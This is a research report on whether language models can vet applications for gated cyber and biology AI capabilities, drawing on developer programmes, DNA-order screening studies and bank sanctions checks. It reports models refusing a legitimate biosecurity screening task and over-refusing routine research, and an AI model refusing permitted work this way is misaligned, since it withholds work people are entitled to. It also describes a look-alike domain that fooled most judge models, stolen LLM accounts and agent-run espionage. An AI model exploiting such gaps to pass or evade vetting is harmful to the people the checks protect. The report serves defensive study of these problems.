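# Using language models to judge the risk of requests for access to other AI systems

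## What an access request is and what a language model is asked to judge

An access request is an application by a person or an organization to use an AI system, or one capability of it, that the developer keeps closed to the public. Anthropic and OpenAI, the developers of Claude and ChatGPT, both spent 2026 building programmes to take such requests for computer security work and biology. This report examines whether a language model could read these applications and how far a developer could trust its findings. The closed system is called the *gated system*. The language model that reads the request and returns findings, a score or a recommendation is called the *judge model*.

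Few researchers have tested judge models directly on access requests. Much of the evidence comes from similar tasks, especially screening customers who order synthetic DNA, and applying it to access requests takes some care. The developers' own rules are direct evidence of what a judge would have to decide, but not of how well a model would decide it.

### Why some capabilities sit behind an application

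Security work is dual use because the skills that let a defender find and repair a vulnerability also let an attacker find and exploit it. Anthropic gives this reason in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) for shipping its public models with safeguards that block most cyber work. In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* separated activity that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, from activity that defenders also need, such as exploiting a vulnerability. Ransomware stayed blocked even for approved applicants, but people who could show a legitimate defensive purpose could get access for exploitation. Access requests therefore concern acts that look much the same whoever performs them, so the judge has to look at the applicant instead.

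A developer can sometimes avoid deciding whether to grant access by providing only the model's results. In *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), Anthropic argued that the riskiest situation is direct access, where a malicious user can try to steer the model, and that a product that returns only a patch or a security alert carries much less risk. But penetration testers and malware analysts usually want to use the model itself. As Vanagas, Mačijauskas and Lopata (2026) point out in *Capability-Gated Language Models*, developers today vary what different users can do by whole accounts and whole models, through filters, verified tiers and restricted releases. Approving a request can therefore allow much more than the task it describes.

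The practice of vetting the person comes from banking, where know-your-customer (KYC) rules require a business to verify who its clients are before serving them. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (2023) proposed the same duty for companies that rent out large amounts of computing power. Its proposal would also let the US government make them report high-risk customers and turn some away. Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026), in *Know Your Scientist*, applied the idea to biological AI tools, such as models that design proteins. They argue that developers should at least vet users because they cannot reliably judge the output, since users can get round keyword filters, searches for similarity to known pathogens miss new designs, and nobody can yet reliably predict from a sequence whether a protein is dangerous.

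In this scheme, a researcher applies through a home institution, which confirms the person's identity and role and vouches for the proposed use. The company hosting the tool keeps a list of institutions it trusts to do this, and requires more of them for more dangerous tools. It also rejects anyone on a government exclusion list, such as the US Treasury's sanctions list, or convicted under biological weapons statutes. Later layers screen the tool's outputs and monitor the account over time.

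Much of this needs no language model, since ordinary software can match a name against a list. That makes the banking model attractive, but a sanctions list contains only people whom a government has already singled out, so it misses first-time misusers. Feldman and colleagues accept that identity checks without monitoring miss gradual misuse. Vouching is also harder to apply in computer security, where a legitimate applicant may be a lone bug hunter or a firm of nine people with no university behind it. For these applicants, someone has to weigh the evidence case by case.

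### From ad hoc decisions to published criteria

In 2024 developers had published very little about how they did this weighing. In *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions*, Kembery and Reed (2024) called developers' procedures "ad hoc, opaque, and lacking in empirical substantiation". One of their examples was OpenAI's safety framework at the time, which mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but gave no criteria for who counted as trusted. Kembery and Reed worked mainly from what the published frameworks left out, which is good evidence that the procedures were opaque but weaker evidence that decisions inside the companies were ad hoc.

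They wanted each company to adopt a "Responsible Access Policy", under which it would test what a model can do under different kinds of access, assess the risk profile of different kinds of user, and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. To present the results clearly, they drew up an Access Assessment Matrix. Its rows are user groups (governments and AI safety institutes, trusted auditors and partners, the research community, the public). Its columns are types of access: a chat window, a programming interface for sampling the model's outputs, a programming interface for fine-tuning it, and a download of its weights. Each cell contains an assessment of the evidence, ranging from strong evidence that this access would be safe and beneficial, through a need for more research, to signs that the risks might outweigh the benefits.

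A company can use such a grid to decide whether researchers as a group should be able to fine-tune a model. A judge model would assess what the grid doesn't cover, which is whether a particular applicant is a researcher and what that applicant wants.

Some of what Kembery and Reed asked for now exists. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) recommends that developers of biological tools use risk tiers. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, built a related matrix for the outside evaluators who test models for safety. They rated how severe each security risk, such as model theft or stolen credentials, is under each of six types of access. They still found the risks of such access poorly mapped and inadequately standardized. The bigger change is that developers now run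 programmes with written tiers and at least some written criteria.

### Two programmes in late 2026

Until the autumn, Anthropic offered access through two programs. Project Glasswing gave Claude Mythos, a model with strong cyber capabilities, to a small group of organizations that secure critical software. The Cyber Verification Program relaxed the safeguards on other Claude models for vetted professionals. On 6 October 2026, Anthropic expanded the Cyber Verification Program to three tiers and began moving Glasswing members into it. As of early December, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) described the tiers as follows.

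| Tier | Work it opens up | Who may apply | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, triage and validation of vulnerabilities | Organizations and individuals | Two days |
| Red Team Access | Authorized penetration testing, development of exploits and offensive tools | Organizations, up to 75 users | Two weeks, currently longer because of demand |
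| Specialized Access | Authorized testing of critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers | Organizations, up to 25 users | None |

Each organization files one application. In October, Anthropic placed each applicant at the highest tier its information supported. By December, applicants chose the tier themselves and received any lower tier they qualified for while Anthropic continued its review. Every organization supplies its legal name, address and registration number, identifies the person applying, describes its security work and attests to a set of security controls. Higher tiers require stricter controls. Red Team applicants must attest to controls including background checks and organization-controlled devices. They also send proof of their standing. An established testing firm can do this with one item, such as a recognized accreditation or a recent credit for discovering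 a vulnerability. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check at the source, such as a public registry or a certification directory, and warns that a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. It reviews every Specialized Access application together with the US government.

The October version of Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) also gave five grounds on which an organization might not be eligible:

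- Its main business falls outside defensive work.
- Anthropic cannot confirm who it is and what it does.
- It operates in an environment where someone might divert the capabilities or compel it to give access. Anthropic considers the legal and regulatory setting here.
- It primarily serves military, intelligence or law enforcement customers, which in Anthropic's view raises the risk that capabilities get passed on or repurposed.
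- It has applied for a tier whose requirements it does not meet.

Of the five grounds, those about environment and clientele are the least mechanical. The discussion of stereotyping considers whether they are fair. By early December Anthropic had removed the list from the page, which now gave applicants more detail about what to send but less about why they might be refused.

OpenAI opened its programme in February 2026 with *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber*. By August, when Engadget reported on an expansion in *OpenAI gives Daybreak partners access to a more powerful cybersecurity model*, the programme was called Daybreak and had two tiers. Daybreak Blue covers work like malware analysis, incident response and checking that a patch works. Daybreak Red covers advanced authorized security assessments and controlled vulnerability research, and only organizations can get it through the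 normal process. The most specialized model, GPT-6 Cyber, requires a further approval beyond Red. OpenAI says it considers identity and trust verification, risk, the intended use, and the applicant's ability to strengthen the wider cybersecurity ecosystem, but it does not publish how it weighs these factors. It also says that approval is not automatic and that buying a contract does not guarantee it.

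The published requirements for biology are shorter. OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* is a form for organizations, with four conditions: a complete and accurate application, a verifiable identity and affiliation, a research purpose consistent with the institution's mission, and willingness to supply more documents before and after approval. The customer must report any material change to its answers. Organizations that need OpenAI's most capable biology models have a separate route to GPT‑Rosalind. To check the condition about mission, a judge model has to compare descriptions of the research and the institution's mission rather than look up a fact. A cancer institute that wants help with tumour genomics clearly meets this condition. If the same institute asked about the transmissibility of influenza, it might have a good reason, but it would need to explain it.

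### Who, or what, reads the applications

Anthropic and OpenAI do not say, in the help pages, forms and announcements for these programmes, whether a language model reads access requests.

Anthropic and OpenAI disclose only part of their process. Both use an outside company, Persona, for identity or business checks. Anthropic says in *Identity verification on Claude* that it uses the verification data only to confirm who someone is. In OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding*, a company submits an intake form, Persona verifies the business, and OpenAI runs "internal eligibility and suitability checks" before a decision is made. Verification and decision are therefore separate steps, but OpenAI does not describe who or what carries out the internal checks. For a separate partner programme, OpenAI says in *Daybreak Defense Network* that its team will review each expression of interest, which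 suggests that people do the review, though software could still help them.

The closest thing to a statement of intent is OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (April 2026), which says the company wanted clear, objective criteria for access and aimed at "automating these processes over time" rather than relying on manual decisions. OpenAI was then expanding access to thousands of individual defenders and hundreds of teams, and it already had automated identity verification for individuals. Such automation need not involve a language model, since it could consist of passport checks and fixed rules. But fixed rules cannot assess a written description of a red team's work, so a language model is the obvious candidate for a company that wants to process thousands of these descriptions quickly. This last point is an inference from the companies' stated aims and targets.

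### Four jobs and one small firm

Reading an application involves several tasks, which an invented example helps to distinguish. Ponte Velha Security is a nine-person company in Porto that breaks into its clients' computer systems, with their permission, to find weaknesses before criminals do. It registered sixteen months ago, and its clients are three hospital groups, a port operator and a regional police force. It applies for Anthropic's Red Team Access and writes that it will use Claude to develop exploits that test whether the weaknesses it finds are real.

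Having no accreditation in its own name, the firm comes under the December rules for smaller testing firms. It needs a business registration at least one year old, public information about its services, at least two testers with offensive security certifications, and a redacted statement of work, test report or client reference from the last twelve months. It sends all of these. (Approval would cover only work on its own systems. To use Claude on the hospitals' systems it needs a second approval, for a managed service.)

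*Verification* means checking claims about the past and present, such as whether the registration number belongs to this company, whether the certifying body issued certificates to the two testers, whether the testers work for the company, and whether the hospital report is genuine. These questions already have answers, many of which can be found in a registry or by phone. The hospital report is harder to verify because the redaction that protects the hospital also removes details a checker would want. A human can still check a judge model's findings line by line and see where it went wrong.

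Even if everything checks out, nobody yet knows what will happen once the firm has its access. Predicting *downstream use* means estimating what the applicant, or anyone else the access reaches, will do with the gated system. In Ponte Velha's case, that includes the founders, a tester who leaves next year on bad terms, and anyone who steals an employee's laptop. Accurate documents are some evidence of what these people will do, but far from conclusive. The answer should be a probability, and it should start from the *base rate*, the share of all applicants who would misuse the access, which neither company has published.

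An *ethical-risk rating* is a score or category for how harmful or objectionable the proposed use would be, assuming the description is accurate. An exploit that works on one hospital's patient records will probably work at every other hospital with the same software, so even authorized use carries some danger. For the police client, testing the force's own network protects people's data, but many people would object to finding ways into suspects' phones, even if that work were lawful and accurately described in the application. Checking a registry or waiting to see what happens can't settle whether a use is objectionable, so the rating depends on a standard that someone has to choose.

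The next step is to decide whether to approve the request, refuse it, grant a lower tier, ask for more evidence, or pass the case to a human reviewer, which is called *escalation*. This decision depends partly on facts that aren't in the application, such as how much damage a mistake at this tier could do and how many reviewers are free this week. A company could have a judge model do the checking and leave the decision to its staff. It could also let the model approve only requests for Defense Access and escalate requests for any higher tier.

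The published criteria mix these jobs. OpenAI's "identity and trust verification" is mostly verification, and its "risk considerations" look like prediction with some ethics. The applicant's ability to strengthen the ecosystem is a benefit to weigh against the risk, so it matters only to the decision. Anthropic's ground about diverted or compelled access is a prediction, whatever facts it rests on. Each job needs its own evidence, because a model's success at one is weak evidence that it can be trusted with another. For example, catching every false registration number doesn't show that a model can foresee the disgruntled tester.

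### Two ways to be wrong

A *false approval* grants access to an applicant who goes on to misuse it, and a *false refusal* denies access to one who would have used it properly. If Ponte Velha is a front for a ransomware gang, approving it mostly harms third parties, the hospitals and companies that the gang attacks, and after them the developer's reputation. If Ponte Velha is what it appears to be, refusing it harms the firm, which loses work, and its clients, whose security weaknesses stay open for longer.

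The two costs fix how much risk a developer should accept. Let *p* be the probability that the applicant will misuse the access, *A* the cost of a false approval and *R* the cost of a false refusal. With only a yes or a no available, refusing is the cheaper choice when

*p* × *A* > (1 − *p*) × *R*, which is the same as *p* > *R* / (*A* + *R*).

If a false approval is 99 times as bad as a false refusal, the approval threshold is 1%. If it is nine times as bad, the threshold is 10%. Suppose Ponte Velha's probability is 3%, and the stricter ratio applies to Red Team Access and the milder one to Defense Access. The firm should then get the lower tier, Defense Access, but not Red Team Access. These numbers are made up, but they show why a judge model that returns only "low risk" is of limited use. Half a percent and three percent could both be called low risk, yet they lead to different decisions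 on Red Team Access. Someone also has to choose values for *A* and *R*, because the application doesn't contain them.

Developers also get different evidence about the two errors. A refused firm can complain, but nobody observes what it would have done with the access. Developers learn that an approved firm misused its access only if someone traces the harm back to its account. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has published a rate for either error, though both admit that errors happen. In July Anthropic wrote that it expected to decline some eligible applications incorrectly, and offered an appeal form. In December it was telling refused applicants to try again after seven days. OpenAI states in *Request Daybreak Access* that it does not expect its vetting to prevent all misuse, and that the vetting works alongside other safeguards.

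Refused applicants have had little explanation or recourse. In August OpenAI allowed no retries or appeals after a failed Daybreak verification. By November it allowed another attempt where the verification flow offered one, but its support staff still could not override a decision or explain the checks behind it. Over the same months OpenAI found a technical fault in its verification process and removed access from the affected individual Daybreak Blue accounts, apologizing and inviting their owners to reapply. It has not said what the fault was or how many accounts it affected. An account approved because of the fault counts as a false approval only if its owner went on to misuse it. Any real defender who lost access was falsely refused, at least until a new application was approved.

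## Checking whether the applicant is who they say they are

Verification is the easiest of the four jobs because the facts already exist when the application arrives. This also makes a judge model's work easy to grade. A developer could take a few hundred old applications, establish the facts by hand and count how many the model got wrong. The developer couldn't grade predictions of misuse this way until the applicants had had time to misuse their access.

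No developer seems to have published such a count for access requests. The closest evidence comes from tests of the same kind of checking on customers of DNA suppliers and banks.

### What DNA suppliers check

Laboratories buy synthetic DNA from commercial suppliers. Nearly all of it goes to harmless work, but someone could use the right pieces to build a dangerous virus, so many suppliers screen orders in two steps. Software first compares the ordered sequence with databases of regulated pathogens. If it finds a match, which the industry calls a *sequence of concern*, the supplier then checks whether the customer has a legitimate reason for ordering it. Similarly, an AI developer with a gated system has to judge distant customers who could use it for good or harm.

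Carter, Boldrini and Alexanian (2026), in *Implementing emerging customer screening standards for nucleic acid synthesis*, compared four sets of guidance from 2024 and found broad agreement on what to check. Suppliers should confirm every customer's identity. For a sequence of concern, they should also confirm the customer's legitimacy, meaning a genuine affiliation with a genuine life-science institution, and a legitimate use for that sequence. Suppliers can verify identity and legitimacy, but they can only partly verify legitimate use, because they can look up whether a customer has published on the organism but not what the customer will do with the DNA. They ask for a written description of the planned use, and report that customers often write just "research purposes".

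Some of the standard checks are weak. Carter and colleagues drew on the experience of IBBIS, a Geneva non-profit that writes screening forms for suppliers. They report that few countries publish a well-structured sanctions list, and that a match may be a different person with the same name. Email addresses are also unreliable. Suppliers told Carter's team that legitimate researchers in parts of Sub-Saharan Africa often use personal accounts, even at well-established universities. For riskier orders, the IBBIS guidance therefore suggests a live call, a government identity document or an outside identity service like the one Anthropic and OpenAI buy from Persona.

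Suppliers also differ in how they screen orders. In June 2025 NIST, the US standards institute, ordered DNA that included a stretch of the smallpox virus. The first supplier flagged the order and asked for follow-up screening, but others that received the same order followed different processes. As late as July 2026 no country explicitly required suppliers to screen customers. A White House policy of 5 November requires researchers with federal life-science funding to buy only from suppliers that verify their customers, and takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* points out that the policy does not cover privately funded buyers.

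Practice is patchy partly because checking customers is expensive. British estimates put the cost of the customer check on a flagged order at £73, compared with £0.53 for checking the sequence. Most of the work in a customer check is searching public records, which is why people began trying language models on it.

### Five models against two experts

The fullest test so far is by Acelas, Palya and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening*. They assembled profiles of 41 real researchers from publications, patents and news reports, and paired each with a simulated order for a sequence of concern. Sixteen were academics who worked with such sequences, eleven worked on them in industry, and seven did other life-science research that didn't fit the order. The last seven worked at institutions on the US Consolidated Screening List,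 which combines the government's sanctions and export-control lists.

For each profile the screener had five tasks:

- Confirm that the customer currently works at the institution named.
- Confirm that the institution is a genuine life-science organization.
- Confirm that the email domain belongs to it.
- Check the customer and the institution against sanctions lists.
- Find earlier work related to the ordered sequence.

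On the first four, the screener had to raise a flag, raise no flag, or say the evidence was inconclusive. A flag could mean either a concern or just that the screener had found nothing.

The study tested five models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, xAI's Grok 4, and two open-source models, MiniMax M2 and GLM 4.6. Each ran once with web search alone and once with four added tools, making ten configurations. The added tools searched a database of biomedical papers, the Consolidated Screening List, and researchers' profiles and publication lists at ORCID, a registry of scientists. Two of the study's coauthors split the 41 profiles between them to provide a human baseline. One had spent over a year developing tools and standards for this kind of screening, and the other builds compliance software for DNA suppliers.

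Acelas graded the flags by hand. A smaller model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, graded everything else: whether the sources were independent of the customer, whether they supported the claims, and whether the earlier work was relevant. A LinkedIn profile failed as a source, as it usually would in an application to Anthropic.

| | Gemini 2.5 Pro with tools | Two human experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 90.2% | 89.0% |
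| All measures together | 89.8% | 79.7% |
| Cost per customer | $1.18 | $14.04 |
| Time per customer | 2.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

The best model and the experts did about equally well on flags, differing by about two of the 164 decisions (four flags on each of 41 profiles). The experts beat only two of the ten configurations on this measure. Across all measures, the configurations scored between 83.7% and 89.8%. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored lowest with web search alone and highest with the added tools. Spending more on a model didn't improve the results.

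Of the $1.18, 10 cents pays for the model and its searches, and the rest pays for a person to read the model's report and decide on the order. Neither the $1.18 nor the $14 includes correspondence with the customer after that decision, which probably explains part of the gap between $14 and the British estimate of £73. For an AI developer, saving $13 on an application that may cover 75 users hardly matters. The time saved might matter, since Anthropic's decisions on Red Team Access were running past their two-week target in December because of demand.

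### Where the models went wrong

A 90% rate still leaves about sixteen wrong flags among 41 customers. Acelas and colleagues sorted a sample of 126 flag errors from all the screeners, human and machine. In 40%, the screener didn't follow the study's criteria, for instance by flagging a biology department as outside the life sciences because its university was on a sanctions list. In 26%, the screener missed something that others found, such as a researcher's move to a new institution. Missing or broken answers made up 21%, and 11% were cases that the criteria didn't settle. Only one error in the sample came from misreading a source. About 15% of responses contained some factual inaccuracy, but it rarely changed the flag.

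The added tools helped most with sanctions, because the official lists are hard to reach through an ordinary web search. But they made the models worse at finding earlier work, mainly for customers in industry. Models with the tools ran fewer web searches and so missed patents and news reports that academic databases leave out. Most applicants for cyber access resemble these industry customers. Ponte Velha's founders, for example, may have a credit for a reported vulnerability or a talk at a security conference, but probably no ORCID record. A developer that gives its judge model a set of databases should also make it search the open web.

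Errors also varied by region. The models did best on European customers, perhaps because English-language sources document them better. For Chinese customers, the models missed a warranted flag in 15.0% of email-domain checks, compared with under 5% elsewhere, mostly because they accepted personal addresses from otherwise reputable researchers. They also left 7.5% of sanctions checks on Chinese customers undetermined, since some institutions are on one country's list but not another's. For American customers, the models missed a flag in 10.0% of affiliation checks and raised a false one in 10.0%, but this may be chance because the sample included only six Americans. These differences don't amount to stereotyping, which needs a different kind of test.

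The Chinese email errors counted as errors because the study scored flags against its criteria, which called for flagging a personal address. Given what suppliers told Carter and colleagues about African researchers, a model that overlooks a reputable scientist's personal address may have judged the person correctly while breaking the rule. The 90.2% therefore measures how well the model applied the criteria. It can't measure how well the model caught impostors, because there were none among the 41.

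### How much the comparison can bear

Acelas and colleagues acknowledge weaknesses in their comparison. Acelas set the right answers after reading all the responses, and could often tell from the phrasing which screener had written them. The two experts knew the research plan but had no training on the task, and worked from an earlier version of the instructions. The models' prompts had been revised repeatedly on ten practice profiles. That probably explains part of the humans' low overall score, since the revisions gave the models guidance on what counted as an acceptable source. Comparing the flags is fairer, because nobody had tuned the prompts on them.

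With 41 profiles, the study could reliably detect only differences of roughly 10 to 14 percentage points between two screeners, so a model described as "level with the experts" could still be noticeably worse or better than them. Some of the people involved also have an interest in the outcome. Acelas's proposal *AI to screen DNA orders* had raised $26,000 for work on such a tool, and one of the two experts sells into the same market. It would be unfair to make much of this, since the study reports many of its own faults, but an independent repeat would be worthwhile.

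No one seems to have published a replication of the tests by Acelas and colleagues. Palmer and Bream, the founders of the start-up safely.bio, wrote in a 2026 funding appeal that their product Verify had outperformed the best public tool for screening DNA customers, and that a preprint would follow shortly. The preprint does not appear to have come out by early December. Without a method or a number, the claim can't count as evidence yet. The five models that Acelas and colleagues tested all date from before November 2025, so current models may well have lower error rates.

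### The firm that borrowed a name

The most worrying result comes from a side experiment with a single case. Acelas and colleagues adapted a fabricated customer profile from the Engineering Biology Research Consortium so that the customer claimed to work for "PathoSense Labs", with a website at pathosense.org. A real Belgian biotech company called PathoSense uses pathosense.com. All ten configurations identified most of the warning signs in the profile, but eight mistook the fake company for the real one. Most of them found accurate information about the Belgian company and treated it as evidence that the fake one was legitimate.

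Each fact in such a report can be true and well sourced, so a reviewer who checks the citations will find nothing wrong. The mistake is the unstated assumption that the applicant and the company in the sources are the same. One case isn't enough to estimate an error rate, and Acelas and colleagues report no human result for it, so people may be just as easy to fool. But the trick requires only a domain name and a plausible email address.

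An impostor could do the same to Ponte Velha by registering a similar domain and applying in its name. Checking the company's registration number wouldn't expose the impostor, who can copy it because it is public, and neither would checking the testers' certifications, which are also genuine. But the impostor doesn't control anything that belongs to the real firm, so the developer could send a code to the address in the company register, or phone a number listed there instead of the one on the application. Ordinary software can do some of this verification, and a judge model could be told to treat every fact about the company as unproven until the verification is done.

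*Biosecurity in the age of synthetic nucleic acids* notes that a malicious customer may work inside a legitimate institution. Even a perfect identity check would not stop such a person, because they are who they say they are. Any remaining protection has to come from predicting what they will do with access or from monitoring them after approval.

### Models that decline to screen

Acelas and colleagues planned to test more models but dropped several, including OpenAI's GPT-5, o1 and o3 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet. These models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds because the order mentioned dangerous pathogens, even though the task was a safety check. The study therefore doesn't show how some of the most capable models of the time would have done.

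Refusals of this sort don't track danger very well. LatchBio's *Benchmarking Refusals in Agentic Biology* describes 61 routine research tasks and 46 fictional ones that conceal a biological hazard. Across 16 configurations of models and software, refusal rates ran from 7% to 74% on the routine tasks and from 1% to 62% on the hazardous ones. Many configurations refused legitimate work at least as often as they refused the concealed hazards. The percentages don't carry over to customer checks, since these were research tasks, but they are a reason not to treat a refusal as a finding about the applicant.

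OpenAI and Anthropic would presumably use their own models to read access requests, and could relax the safeguards for internal use. An outside screening company may not have that option. Either way, the software around the judge model needs a rule for when the model declines to answer. Counting a refusal as a rejection would mainly hurt applicants whose work sounds most alarming, such as virologists and professional exploit developers, so the sensible default is to escalate those requests.

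### Applicants with a thin public record

Acelas and colleagues found the 41 researchers through papers, patents or news reports, so all of them had a public record. Real customers include technicians, students and employees of companies that avoid publicity. Error rates are probably higher for these people, and many of the errors will be false alarms, because a screener who finds nothing may raise a flag. Acelas and colleagues expect the burden to fall hardest on researchers in low- and middle-income countries.

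In an early draft of its order form, IBBIS told suppliers to get a biosafety officer's signature from any established institution, and to ask only new or little-known ones for other evidence. IBBIS then learned from feedback that some highly reputable laboratories, including some funded by the Institut Pasteur, have no formal approval process. Under the current form, if a customer has no such approval to show, or the institution is unfamiliar, the supplier looks for at least two signs of legitimacy, such as legal registration, biosafety training or an official certification for work with biological materials.

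This experience counts against relying too heavily on Feldman and colleagues' scheme, in which a home institution vouches for each user of a biological AI tool. It also suggests that a judge model should report whether it found evidence against a claim or no evidence either way, rather than just flagging the applicant when it finds nothing. If it finds no evidence either way, the developer can ask the applicant for a document. Anthropic's December rules for smaller testing firms such as Ponte Velha already work roughly like this. But applicants' documents are easier to forge than public records, so this fairer approach also makes impersonation easier.

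### Bank checks

Banks have screened customers for much longer than DNA suppliers have, and their usual problem is too many alerts. Software checks each customer's name against the sanctions lists. Nearly all the matches are false, and junior analysts clear them by comparing names and dates of birth. Huyut (2026), in *Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?*, tested whether language models could do this instead. He built 12,200 synthetic customers from the British and EU lists, including 1,200 listed people with altered spellings or slightly wrong dates. Three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers, then judged the alerts under a one-page policy. He also applied a simple rule that cleared a customer only if the date of birth conflicted with every date on the list.

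The models saved senior investigators a lot of work. Out of every 1,000 customers screened, the rule referred 24.4 innocent people to them, while the models referred between 0.6 and 16.9. The models were usually able to distinguish a different surname from a different spelling of the same one, which the rule could not do.

Safety was harder to establish. Before the experiment, Huyut decided that the models would pass if their rate of missed listed persons was no more than two percentage points above the rule's. They passed, missing 1.5% to 2.2% against the rule's 1.8%. But the rule should have missed nobody, and Huyut traced its misses to a bug in his own data. The bug had given 21 of the listed persons dates that did conflict under the policy, so clearing them was correct. Without those 21, the rule missed no one, the models still missed 1.6% to 2.2%, and none of them could be shown to stay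 within the two-point margin.

Each of the three models had a different weakness. One treated small date discrepancies as conflicts, although the policy expressly ruled this out. Another treated names with typing errors or a different word order as different names. The third often analysed the case correctly but cleared the customer anyway, which accounted for 17 of its 24 misses. A few lines of code that compare the model's stated findings with its decision would catch most of these errors.

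Huyut concludes that software should compare the dates and the model should judge only the names, though he didn't test this arrangement. The same division would suit access requests. Software would check whether a registration is at least a year old, and the model would judge whether a firm's published services match the penetration testing in its application. The exact rates are less useful here, because the customers were synthetic and the models were of moderate size and ran without extended reasoning.

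Some names never reached the models because the initial name search missed them. That search found every listed person when the spelling matched exactly, but only 69% of those whose Arabic names appeared in a Turkish spelling. A second search method raised this to 74%. A developer that tests only its judge model, and not the search that supplies it with material, would miss failures like these.

Other researchers have tried models on looser questions about a customer's reputation. Chernakov, Jafarnejad and Frank (2026), in *An Agentic LLM Framework for Adverse Media Screening in AML Compliance*, built an agent that searches the web for damaging news about a person and turns it into a score. They report that it could separate politicians, sanctioned people and people on regulators' watchlists from academics with clean records. The agent is useful for finding known offenders, but these groups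 are fairly easy to tell apart, and someone planning a first offence would look like the academics in such a search.

### What the human reviewer is for

Acelas and colleagues want people to keep deciding whether to ship an order. They argue that a fully automatic system could carry a language model's biases into its decisions, that the error rates are still too high where a false approval could enable misuse, and that human reviewers can adapt when new ways of cheating appear.

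The study's own data give little support to the argument from error rates. The experts made about as many flag errors as the best model, and mostly of the same kinds. A human reviewer helps only by catching the model's mistakes, and the study didn't measure whether that happened. It did measure the review time, which was 72 seconds, or $1.08 at $54 an hour. In that time a person can notice that a report is thin or contradicts itself, but can't repeat five checks and would be unlikely to spot that pathosense.org is the wrong company.

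The argument from bias is also untested, since Acelas and colleagues did not evaluate the reviewers' decisions or a model's. I think the argument from adaptation is the strongest of the three.

The same judge model reads every application, so a trick that works once will work again until someone notices. Eight of ten configurations failed to detect the same look-alike. A human reviewer who has spotted one borrowed name can start looking for others right away.

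If a developer saves time by letting the judge model clear the easy applications and escalate only the doubtful ones, no person will review the cases in which the model misses a problem. The look-alike firm and Huyut's missed persons were all cases of this kind. Huyut therefore recommends that banks draw their samples for human review from the customers a model has cleared. He adds that an EU rule, which applies to banks from July 2027, requires "meaningful human intervention" in automated decisions about customers, and that a model reduces this intervention when it sends fewer alerts to people.

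For access requests, this would mean having a reviewer recheck from scratch a random sample of the applications that the judge model found to be in order, without seeing the model's report. In Ponte Velha's case, the reviewer would phone the number listed in the company register and ask whether anyone at the firm had applied.

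## Predicting what an applicant will do with the access

Even if every document from Ponte Velha Security is genuine and someone at the firm confirms the application by phone, the developer only knows who is asking. It still has to estimate downstream use, which is what anyone who ends up with the access will do with it.

A forecast of downstream use gives the probability of a particular event in a particular period, such as a 0.5% chance that someone will use this account within a year to attack a system without permission. Nobody can score the forecast until the year is over, and then only if someone finds out what happened.

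Listing the conceivable uses of a system is different from predicting what an applicant will do with it. A language model can easily list twenty ways to misuse an exploit-writing tool, but most of them would apply equally to every penetration tester in the programme. Such a list may help a developer design its access tiers, but it can't serve as a judge model's risk assessment because it doesn't distinguish one applicant from another.

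No one seems to have published a study comparing a language model's forecasts of misuse by applicants for a gated system with what the applicants then did. The direct evidence consists of developers' monitoring rules and reports of misuse. The evidence on accuracy comes from forecasts of other things, including elections, survey answers, school grades and births.

### Four routes from approval to harm

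Some applicants plan the misuse before they apply. Their applications can look ordinary because the work they describe is close to the work they want to do. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* describes an operator who ran groups of Claude agents as autonomous penetration testers and left 80 to 90% of the tactical work to them. Ponte Velha's business is also penetration testing. An applicant who hides their intent chooses nearly everything the judge model reads, so the judge has to rely on inconsistencies, which a careful applicant will mostly avoid.

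Other applicants are honest when they apply but change their plans later. Ponte Velha might lose two hospital contracts and accept a client it would once have turned down, or a tester might fall out with the founders. The application can't reveal these changes because they haven't happened yet.

Access can also pass to other people. A tester might lend a colleague his login, or a client might ask for an exploit and use it on a competitor. To limit this, Anthropic lets an approved firm that runs a managed service give its customers only finished work, such as a report or patched code. The customers may not prompt the model or see its raw output. The application contains the firm's promise to follow these rules but little evidence about whether it will.

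Finally, thieves can steal even an honest applicant's account. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes underground markets for credentials that give access to language models. Sugue's *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (2026) reports from the same investigation that thieves sometimes ran up more than $100,000 in charges in a single day. An account with fewer safeguards would presumably be worth more to them. The security controls the firm attests to in its application are relevant to this risk. Anthropic has given Defense Access customers until 15 December 2026 to adopt phishing-resistant login and stop using API keys, the codes that programs use to call the model. Until then the keys expire every seven days.

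A single risk score combines these routes, although they need different responses. Stronger logins, for example, reduce the risk of theft but don't help against a front company. A judge model that estimated the risk of each route separately would be more useful to the person deciding, even if the four estimates were rough.

### Nine misusers among 509 flags

Misuse is probably rare among applicants, and rare events are hard to predict even with a good judge. In an invented example, ten of 10,000 applicants would misuse the access, and the judge model flags 90% of them but also wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would then flag nine misusers and about 500 applicants who would not misuse the access.

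| | Would misuse the access | Would use it properly | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 9 | about 500 | about 509 |
| Not flagged | 1 | about 9,490 | about 9,491 |

The chance that a flagged applicant is a misuser is

(0.9 × 0.001) / (0.9 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 1.8%.

About one flag in 57 is correct, and one applicant who would misuse the access still gets through. If the developer refused everyone flagged, it would turn away about 500 honest applicants to stop nine dishonest ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much harm comes from refusing an honest applicant and how much from admitting a dishonest one.

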